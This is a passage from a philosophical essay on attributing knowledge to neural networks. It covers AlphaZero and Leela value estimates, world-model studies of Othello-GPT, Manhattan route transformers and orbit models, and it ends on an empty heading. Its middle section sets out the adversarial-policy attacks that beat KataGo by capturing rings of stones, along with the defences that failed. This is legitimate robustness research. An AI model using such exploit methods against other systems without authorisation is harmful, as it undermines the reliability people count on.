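In *Knowledge and Knowledge Attribution in Neural Networks*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2021) defends taking such talk literally. She starts from researchers' claims that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, discovered a great deal of Go knowledge by playing itself, and that the face-recognition network FaceNet learns to recognise people from photographs. Nagel argues that machine learning shares features with biological learning that justify attributing knowledge to networks, even though this might seem metaphorical or seem to treat programs too much like people. She also argues that studying these features gives a fresh view of what knowledge is and why we attribute it.

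AlphaZero could be compared to a bird that expects food in a certain place, finds less than it expected and adjusts. When AlphaZero predicts a win and loses, its weights are adjusted. Neither learner needs to be able to state reasons, and in both cases repeated correction ties an inner state to the outcome it anticipates. If this history is grounds for saying that the bird knows where the food is, anyone who denies that AlphaZero knows who is winning needs to explain the difference.

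Correction by error can't be enough, though, because the X-ray classifier also learned that way and ended up detecting side markers. The source of the correction has to matter too. The classifier's labels only stood in for the disease, whereas the result of a chess game is what the value is supposed to predict. AlphaZero is closer to the bird in this respect, but its experience is narrower because it consists entirely of games between versions of the same program. If those games never reach a certain kind of position, the program gets no feedback on it, and Go programs with similar training have lost to weak players.

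Another objection is that food matters to a bird but winning doesn't matter to AlphaZero. That may be a reason to deny that the program has desires or is a knower in some fuller sense. But the informational sense requires only that the information guide action, and a program can use a forecast of the result without caring what the result is.

### What a value estimate is about

All this assumes that the value output is about something. One could object that it only ranks moves, and inside the search this is nearly right. Adding 0.2 to every value in the search, as seen from White's side, would shift the averages for all the moves in a given position by the same amount. The search would choose the same moves, so nobody could tell from its play that the values were too high.

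The overall level of the values does matter in training. Suppose AlphaZero reaches many similar positions in self-play and wins 50% of the games, draws 30% and loses 20%. The average result is 0.3. The training program penalises the squared difference between the value and the result, so the average penalty is lowest at a value of 0.3. If every value were 0.2 too high, the values would rank the moves just as well, but the average penalty for these positions would rise by $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The level sometimes also affects behaviour. In 80% of the self-play games that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero resigned once its value implied an expected score of 5% or less, which corresponds to a value of −0.9. If its values were 0.2 too high, it would play on in many games that it now resigns.

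The value can therefore be right or wrong, as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can be. It takes many games to show that a value of 0.3 was wrong, since no single game ends with that result. Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so one could collect the positions where it gives a 70% chance of winning and count how many Leela goes on to win.

It is less clear which games the forecast covers. Every chess position has a theoretical result, which is the result if neither player makes a mistake. Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero as trained to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. But its training data contain only the results of its own games, which include errors and deliberate randomness in the openings. An endgame might be a draw with perfect defence, even though the stronger side wins nine out of ten self-play games and draws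 the tenth. A value of 0.9 would then be accurate about self-play but badly wrong about the theoretical result.

The self-play reading seems better, because self-play results shaped the value. Shea's theory, which looks for the correlation that explains how a system performs its task, probably supports this reading too. AlphaZero's task is to win its games, and its values help because they track who tends to win them. The two readings converge as the program approaches perfect play. Until then, AlphaZero can know through its value output only roughly how games like its own will turn out. A human opponent who takes a value of 0.9 to mean that the position is theoretically won draws a conclusion that the training doesn't support.

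The value also doesn't show which features of the position produced it. A low value for Black can't by itself support a player's claim that the network knows Black's pawns are weak, because an exposed king could produce the same value. To support the claim, we would need a probe that reads pawn weakness and an intervention showing that the value depends on it.

### The network or the network with search

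People who say that AlphaZero or Leela knows something rarely specify whether they mean the network or the whole engine. The difference matters in forgotten puzzles. The Leela network alone chooses a quiet move over a winning sacrifice, but Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine plays the sacrifice if it searches enough.

Part of the explanation is that the network evaluates these positions more accurately one move later. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy had chosen. Comparing the two requires making each move on the board and running the network again, which the search does routinely. The position and the rules already determine which moves win, and the search makes that information usable, so that the choice of move depends on it.

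So the engine can meet all four conditions for knowing that the sacrifice wins, even where the network's policy alone does not. Before the search has run, the engine has only the ability to find out. It is like the ship's crew that could steer by its map without new equipment, except that the crew had already drawn the map. Whether this ability counts as knowledge probably depends on how long the search takes. In forgotten puzzles, the policy's preference for safe moves lengthens the search, because moves with a low probability get fewer early visits. An engine that finds the sacrifice after 800 passes has a better claim to knowledge than one that needs several million, so anyone who says an engine knows something should state how much search it gets.

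The network has knowledge too, not just the engine. The version of Leela in these studies learned from searches guided by an earlier network, and it can use much of what those searches found without running one. Similarly, a person who once worked out a difficult endgame and now plays it from memory still knows how to win it. In the puzzles that the network solves, its activations carry information about the player's second move, which affects its choice of the first.

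Human players raise the same difficulty. A grandmaster may miss a sacrifice in a one-minute game and find it in the same position with ten minutes to think. We would hesitate to say she knew it was there during the short game, but we wouldn't attribute her knowledge of chess to the extra time.

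## Go programs beaten by weak players: how much reliability knowledge needs

AlphaZero's value output is a forecast about games like its own, so an opponent with an unfamiliar style might lead such a program into positions it misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to lead KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, into such positions. KataGo learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. It plays better than any human, but it lost almost every game to the trained opponent, which beginners can beat.

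In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture whatever the opponent does, and dead if nothing can save it.

KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and so which groups will survive. But KataGo uses this prediction only to speed up training, not to choose moves. To test the third condition, that the information guides what the system does, we have to look at the moves. A program that knows a group is in danger should defend it when the game depends on that group.

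### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained only its opponent, whereas in self-play both sides learn. The opponent started with random weights. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could use the network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally the latest one with increasing amounts of search.

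An early opponent learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The trick worked only when KataGo searched very little, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule. They then trained a new opponent against the protected program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new opponent also beat the unprotected KataGo at every search setting they tried.

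| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. The opponent, which used 600 visits, isn't good at Go in general, since one of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about novice level on a public server.

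The adversary wins by placing a small group inside KataGo's territory and letting KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

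People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest on the server. He won again after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make it almost unbeatable. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

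### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent soon lost nearly every game, but after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this network and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a vision transformer to replace KataGo's convolutional network. Information in a convolutional network travels across the board mainly from neighbour to neighbour, whereas in a vision transformer distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Against each defence,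 a newly trained attacker still won many games by capturing a ring of stones, even when the defended program used 65,536 visits of search per move.

| Defence | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defended network's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024 network) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

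The last attacker needed more computation than its victim only because the transformer's training was short. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and it lost 66% of games to the version the rounds started from.

The defended networks rarely lost to attackers they had trained against, but they did lose to variations, such as a longer ring or a smaller group inside it, which people find no harder to handle. Another attacker exploited a different weakness by getting a December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped the network from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

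*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

### The generality problem

Suppose KataGo treats an ordinary group in a corner as alive, and the group is alive. If knowledge requires reliability, we need to know how reliable the process behind this judgement is. But the judgement is an instance of evaluating Go positions, of evaluating groups in games between people, and of evaluating groups that don't form a ring. These processes succeed at different rates, so KataGo's reliability depends on which one we measure. This is an example of Conee and Feldman's generality problem.

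Invented numbers show how much the choice of process matters. Suppose KataGo judges 99.9% of ordinary groups correctly but only 10% of large rings. If a share $f$ of the groups it judges are large rings, its overall success rate is

$$R = 0.999\,(1-f) + 0.10\,f.$$

In ordinary games, where $f$ might be 0.001, the rate is 99.8%. For the same network, it falls to 55% against an opponent who makes half of the groups into rings, and to 10% for rings alone.

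Describing the process more narrowly doesn't solve the problem. Demin and Frolov (2022), in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, discuss a network that recognises a cat in a picture. "Recognising objects" is too broad a description, because the network isn't reliable enough at that. But if we narrow it to "recognising a cat in this picture, at this time, in this situation", the process occurs only once. It is then perfectly reliable whenever its answer is true, so a lucky guess would count as knowledge.

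Looking inside the network might make the choice less arbitrary. If KataGo evaluates rings and other groups by the same calculation, we have little reason to call them separate processes. But this wouldn't determine $f$, which depends on who is playing, so we would still have to choose a range of situations.

One option is to choose the range by the task. Demin and Frolov consider requiring a machine to be right often enough for the job it was built to do, but they object that this doesn't answer the question about knowledge. Choosing by task also gives KataGo more than one range, because people use it for different jobs. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) takes KataGo's win rates and ownership forecasts as the correct answers for about 69,000 positions from human games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership forecasts to measure tension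 on the board. Rings hardly matter for work on ordinary human games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur in under 0.1% of games. But a player who relies on KataGo to beat a determined opponent needs it to be right about rings as well.

### Could KataGo easily have been wrong?

Some epistemologists replace a success rate with a safety condition, which says that someone knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. To apply the condition, we consider possible situations close to the actual one in which the person forms a belief in the same way, and check whether that belief would be true. Henry fails this test among the barn façades because he could easily have looked at a façade and believed it was a barn.

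KataGo's judgment of an ordinary group in an ordinary game seems to pass the test. The players would have to make dozens of different moves to turn the group into a vulnerable ring, so KataGo could not easily have misjudged it. Its judgment of a ring can fail the test even when it is correct. Suppose KataGo treats a ring as safe, and it is. If the ring had a few fewer liberties, it would be in danger and KataGo would probably still treat it as safe, so KataGo was right by luck.

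Situations that only a deliberate opponent would create are a less clear case. One could argue that they are remote. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before they did. Finding the attack took them a great deal of computation. A bank clerk can know that a banknote is genuine even if some extraordinary forger could have fooled her, as long as no such forger is at work nearby.

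But deliberate opponents are normal in Go, since every opponent is trying to make KataGo lose. Once the attack was public, a strong amateur could carry it out, so an error that had been hard to produce became easy, even though the old KataGo network hadn't changed. If knowledge requires safety, a system can therefore lose knowledge because of what other people learn, much as Henry would lose his if somebody built façades along his road. This seems acceptable, but it means that nobody can establish what KataGo knows by examining KataGo alone.

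The result also depends on how many nearby errors are too many. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Mark Heller holds that a true belief is lucky if it is false in even one of the relevant possible situations, with context fixing which are relevant. On Duncan Pritchard's 2005 account, it is lucky if it is false in most nearby situations where the person forms it in the same way. Suppose KataGo is playing an opponent who knows the trick, and a group that could still become a ring is safe for now. On Heller's view, KataGo doesn't know the group is safe if it wrongly goes on treating it as safe in even one relevant continuation. On Pritchard's, it would have to make that mistake in most of them. His version seems too lenient by itself, because a program that was wrong in 40% of nearby situations would pass. Both versions also refer to nearby situations or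 the same way of forming a belief, so they still face the generality problem.

Tseng and colleagues offer a more practical standard, which they call human robustness. A program meets it in a given environment if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better on purpose. For Go, the environment is a set of opponents, which they have to specify because an all-powerful opponent could make any program fail. None of the defended programs meets the standard against attackers that people can afford to train, since an amateur can fend off these attacks almost every time. The standard sensibly excludes errors that nobody could reasonably avoid. But if it were a condition for knowledge, what KataGo knows would depend partly on how well people play.

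KataGo's informational knowledge seems best described separately for each kind of group. KataGo knows that many ordinary groups are alive but doesn't reliably know whether large rings are, so the unrestricted claim that it knows which groups are alive is false.

### A missing concept or a local gap

This leaves open why KataGo fails. It may lack the concept of a living group and use something else that coincides with life in most games, as the X-ray classifier's markers coincided with disease. Or it may have the concept and misapply it to one unusual shape, as people misjudge length when two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in different directions at their ends. They still have the concept of length, and can usually tell which of two lines is longer.

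Wu's account supports the view that the gap is local. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explanation of the attack, he suggests that the network passes a count of liberties from each stone to its neighbours, layer by layer. This gives the correct total for a branching group, but around a ring the counts may return to where they started. The network would then count the same liberties again, and a ring with four liberties might look as safe as a group with eight. Wu was over 70% confident that something like this, together with the rarity of rings in training, was the main cause. He reports that, in many positions, breaking the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded removes the error. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and dramatically changed the network's evaluation, although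 it changed the score by at most one point and left every group's status the same.

The vision transformer's losses suggest that neighbour-to-neighbour counting isn't the whole cause, though the rarity of rings could still explain them. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. They also write that the programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. The strongest evidence that the programs lack a concept is that training on some rings didn't carry over well to others, whereas a person who understands why one ring is in danger doesn't need a new lesson for a longer one.

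The comparison with illusions is also imperfect, because people can measure the lines and correct themselves. KataGo's nearest equivalent is more search, which helps only sometimes. In eight of ten positions that it had misplayed at 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a winning move at 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

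New attacks could help decide between the explanations. The gap would look local if researchers trained KataGo on a wide range of rings and later attackers found no other weakness. If attackers kept finding unrelated misjudgements of living groups, the network would probably lack a general concept. Most successful attacks so far use rings. A KataGo developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, that these include the attack on the vision transformer. The gift attack is an exception, but it depends on the repetition rule as well as on a dead group coming back to life.

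In a second test, researchers would leave some types of ring out of training and then check whether the network could handle them without further practice. Success would suggest that it had acquired the concept rather than memorised cases.

Researchers could also intervene on the network's activations. Wang and colleagues found a few sets of activations in layer 26 that differed strongly between a ring and the same ring with one stone changed. Training on ring positions had also altered these activations. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on them, though the error may begin in earlier layers. If changing these activations corrected KataGo's judgement of many different rings and left its judgement of other groups intact, that would be good evidence that KataGo has a general way of telling whether groups are alive, and that rings disrupt it.

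## Sequence models of board games, streets and orbits: prediction with and without a world model

KataGo may have one general way of telling whether a group is alive, or only many patterns that fit the shapes that usually occur in its games. The same question arises for networks that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Such a network might have a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and helps the network predict or plan in it. It might instead predict the next item correctly from surface patterns in the sequences. Researchers have looked for world models in domains simple enough to describe completely, such as the board game Othello, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets.

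Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text in a chatbot, but they can also be moves in a board game or turns on a route.

### A board inferred from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which start filled. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. One move can therefore change several squares, and anyone who sees only a list of moves has to reconstruct the board to know which moves are legal.

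Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. They represented each of the 60 playable squares as a word and gave the model no board, no rules and no indication of which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

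They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The simplest probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7% when reading from the best layer of the version trained on random games, compared with about 25% in an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions, chose a square in each, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for the disc on that square changed. They had to do this at several successive layers, because later layers also use earlier activations that still reflect the original board. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with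 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in legal play, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Patterns memorised from real games would be unlikely to give the right moves for boards that no game can reach.

The simplest probes had failed because the researchers trained them on the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both this and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can combine the two correctly, as with the two stored digits in the encrypted door reading. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for black, white and empty stayed at about 75%. The intervention also became simpler, since adding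 a fixed set of numbers to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner or erase the disc. The network then made 0.10 errors per position after a change of owner and 0.02 after an erasure.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board and find that the models learned similar board features. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one network.

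### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network first computes the board and then the legal moves. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the moves without the whole board. But changing the board in the activations still changed the predicted moves in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

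*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argued that the network works out even the state of the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. An invented example is that if the last move was on A4, B4 is occupied, and C4 belongs to the player who moved, then B4 now belongs to that player too. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single compact procedure.

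Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. One reader of the report thought a collection of local rules might be close to the best such a network can do.

The local rules are how the network computes its representation of the board, so they aren't evidence that it lacks one. The interventions show that its moves depend on that representation. But the rules are a reason to doubt the network's reliability in unusual positions, since each rule may fail in some rare arrangement, much as KataGo fails on rings.

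### What it means to preserve structure

A world model of a street grid has to reflect the fact that a driver's possible routes onward depend only on where the driver is. Suppose A and B are the north-west and north-east corners of a block, C and D are the south-west and south-east corners, and all four streets are two-way. A driver can get from A to D by going east and then south, or south and then east. The possible routes from D are the same either way.

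Now suppose that a model has learned to continue lists of turns that start at A, and that it allows the following.

| Turns so far | True junction | Next turns the model allows | Turns it allows after also going west |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, south | D | North, west | North, east |
| South, east | D | North, west | East |

The model allows only turns that exist, so a test of whether its next turn is legal will find no mistakes. But after the second route, the model behaves as if there were no street from C up to A. It treats one junction as two places with different surroundings. A driver who came by the second route would notice this only if the street from D to B were closed and the way back to A led through C.

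The model doesn't have to forget how it reached D. A driver can remember her route and still have an accurate map, as long as the memory doesn't change which streets she takes to exist. For a route $s$ that leads to junction $q(s)$, let $L(q(s))$ be the set of all sequences of turns that the streets allow from there, and $L_m(s)$ the set that the model allows after $s$. The model's behaviour preserves the structure of the streets if

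$$L_m(s) = L(q(s)) \quad\text{for every route } s.$$

The right-hand side depends only on where the route ends, so the model must allow the same continuations after any two routes to the same junction.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, apply this definition to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them (a finite automaton). They prove that a model meets the definition if it correctly predicts the full set of legal next steps after every sequence. But a model that predicts next steps almost perfectly may still be very far from meeting it. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that gives every column the same probability, whatever the board position, outputs a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely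 full.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test. In an automaton with no superfluous states, any two states can be told apart by some continuation that is legal from only one of them. That continuation may be long, so a test limited to the next step can miss the difference. The researchers therefore check whether a model accepts the same long continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it recognises the continuations that separate two different states.

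### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets to generate three sets of routes: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and 91 million random routes. Each training sequence gave the start and destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "south-east".

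On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A simple probe could identify the current junction from the activations in more than 90% of cases. By the standards of the Othello work, the models seemed to have learned the map.

The longer tests gave a different result. In the table, "same place" is how often a model treated two routes alike when they led to the same junction and had the same destination. "Different places" is the average share of the separating continuations that it recognised. The last four columns give the share of routes that were valid when the researchers overrode the model's choice of turn with a given probability at each step.

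| Training routes | Same place | Different places | No forced turns | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers simulated detours by replacing the model's turn with a random legal one rather than closing streets, and they made sure the destination could still be reached. The shortest training routes average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would affect roughly a third of the routes at least once. About 31% of the routes failed, which suggests that the shortest-route model seldom recovered from even one unexpected turn.

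Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their program started from the real junctions and added a new street only when a model's route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map from the random-route model contained streets that left a junction in one direction and led in another, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Because the drawing depends partly on the program's rules, the researchers also drew a control map from correct routes, with random wrong turns added at the model's own error rate. The control map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random mistakes in following a correct map.

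However, the same-place test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations reveals a difference. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of doing so, half of all pairs would fail. The random-route model's score of 50% is therefore compatible with fairly small inconsistencies, which may be why it handled forced turns so well.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same-place test 98% of the time, while the version trained on championship games almost never passed it. Replacing 1% of the moves with other legal ones reduced the championship version's share of fully legal games from 100% to 66%, and had almost no effect on the other version. Good players and sensible drivers keep to a small part of what the rules allow, so a network that learns only from them gets few examples of the rest. In both studies, however, that network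 also had far fewer examples overall.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other things, such as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

the attraction between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, with $G$ a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has taken the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer on the positions of the planets, recorded at intervals of either a week or six months. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ above 0.9999.

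Their test looks at how the network learns something new. Any learner has to generalise from its examples, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in one way rather than another. In the four-junction grid, one could label each junction 0 or 1 at random and train a copy of the model on a few labelled routes. If the model organises routes by where they lead, it should give the same label to other routes that end at the same junction. The researchers repeat this with many random labellings and measure how often the model gives matching labels to inputs in the same state and how often it gives different labels to inputs in different states.

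For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the results with those of a learner given the true state directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

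They also trained it to predict the force itself, then used a program that searches for short formulas to find a law that fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the learner with the true state. The network may not contain the five formulas in any sense, because the search returns a formula even for predictions with no simple pattern. But the differences between them show that the network's predictions followed no single law.

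When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the training data carried almost no information about that mass. The force depends on the mass, so one could object that the test required information the orbits don't reveal. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data, after which only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Its implied force law was again wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

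The inductive-bias test also makes the Othello results look less complete. Networks trained to output the whole board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Networks trained on random games also tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. But the same study found that learning to predict moves first helped a transformer learn other facts about the board. It identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that started from random weights. The network's information about the board is therefore useful for new tasks, even if it is skewed towards whatever determines the legal moves.

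### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to how the earlier study presented the data. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn their order from examples. After training, a simple probe could recover the coordinates from these words with an $r^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space can't work out distances, and therefore can't work out the force. This explanation is incomplete, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly and must have recovered fine differences in position somewhere.

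They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network received as input.

| Past positions visible | Probe for the force ($r^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the network has a long memory, its activations encode an ellipse, as in Kepler's account. They encode a force, as in Newton's, if the network is given only two positions, because two are enough to calculate the next position from the force but too few to fit the ellipse well. The networks with the longer memory also predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

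Their data were simpler than the earlier study's, with one planet at a time and a sun of constant mass. The force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, which the network received as input. Linear probes also can't establish that the predictions depend on the force. But the study shows that failing to find Newton's law in a network is only weak evidence that the network has no world model, because it may have a different one that suits its task better.

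### Tests on large language models

Language models are trained on text about Newton's laws and New York's streets, so a test has to separate what they can state from what they can apply. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the force at 10 of the 450 points, and asked them to fill in the missing values. The prompt said that the numbers described a planet orbiting the sun, but not that the missing values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models therefore didn't recognise and apply Newton's law of gravitation without a hint, which is harder than applying it on request.

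The earlier study tested whether language models could identify which statements about three people in three seats were still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but it passed only 21% of the same-place tests, which here used two sets of clues with the same implications. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

*From Word to World* (2025) tested whether language models can predict how an action will change a simulated environment described in text. In SciWorld, which simulates simple science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 57% to 73% when it saw three examples. In WebShop, a more open-ended environment, examples raised scores only to the mid-50s. Smaller open models trained on records of such changes reached 98% in SciWorld and 99% in ALFWorld, another structured environment. Even small error rates still add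 up over many steps, though, and the Manhattan models also did very well one step at a time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, therefore test whether a model can keep a described world running, with each event limiting what can happen later. All eight models' scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking what caused what. Such a test measures outputs, so it can't show whether a model lacks the relevant information or has it and fails to use it. For this reason, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) combines probes, which test whether a model's activations track the facts of a planning problem, with output probabilities, which show whether the model separates valid from invalid actions.

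*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that transformers can learn the structure of a game or of geography but are often reactive rather than truly predictive. The chess network in which Jenner and colleagues found information about a later move is at least a partial exception.

### Whether knowledge needs a world model

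Having a world model is not one of the four conditions for informational knowledge. The thermostat has no world model, yet it knows roughly how warm it is. The shortest-route model can know the next turn on an ordinary route through Manhattan. Its activations usually encode the current junction, its turns vary appropriately with the route so far, and it is almost always right. However, nobody has intervened on its activations to confirm that the encoded junction guides the turn. If the relevant range includes detours, the model doesn't know the next turn, because it isn't reliable on them.

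A world model widens that range with relatively few examples. In a grid of ten blocks by ten, there are 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, but only 121 junctions. A model that organises routes by junction can learn about each junction once and apply this to every route through it, including routes it has never seen, so it needs examples of far fewer routes than a model that treats each one separately. Even an imperfect world model can help, since the random-route model handled forced turns well although it failed half of the same-place tests. But other parts of the network can override a world model, as the last layers of Leela did in the forgotten puzzles, so having one doesn't guarantee reliability.

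For some facts, though, preserving structure is part of knowing them. The model in the four-junction example can know that west is a legal turn after "south, east", but it doesn't know that this route and "east, south" lead to the same place, because its later behaviour doesn't depend on their doing so. To know that, it would have to treat the two routes alike when predicting where it can go next. Knowing enough such facts about a city amounts to having a map of it. Yildirim and Paul draw a related contrast between the instrumental knowledge they grant to language models and people's "worldly" knowledge, which they connect with structured world models.

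The orbit networks show that one domain can have several structures worth preserving. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions is an accurate model of an undisturbed orbit, and a network that uses it can know where the planet will be next. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, predictions from the old ellipse would be wrong, but a network that computed forces could in principle take the star into account. Liu and colleagues make a similar conjecture about situations outside the training data. To test it, researchers would have to give both kinds of network an orbit that changes partway through and see which one's predictions become accurate again.

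## Facts in language models: how they are stored, recalled and lost between prompts

A network with an accurate map of Manhattan can work out routes it has never seen, but a language model cannot work out from the name "Space Needle" that this observation tower is in Seattle. It has to learn the fact from its training text or get it from the user's prompt. Researchers have traced individual facts like this one through a model's layers and tested whether the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded.

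### How weights come to hold a fact

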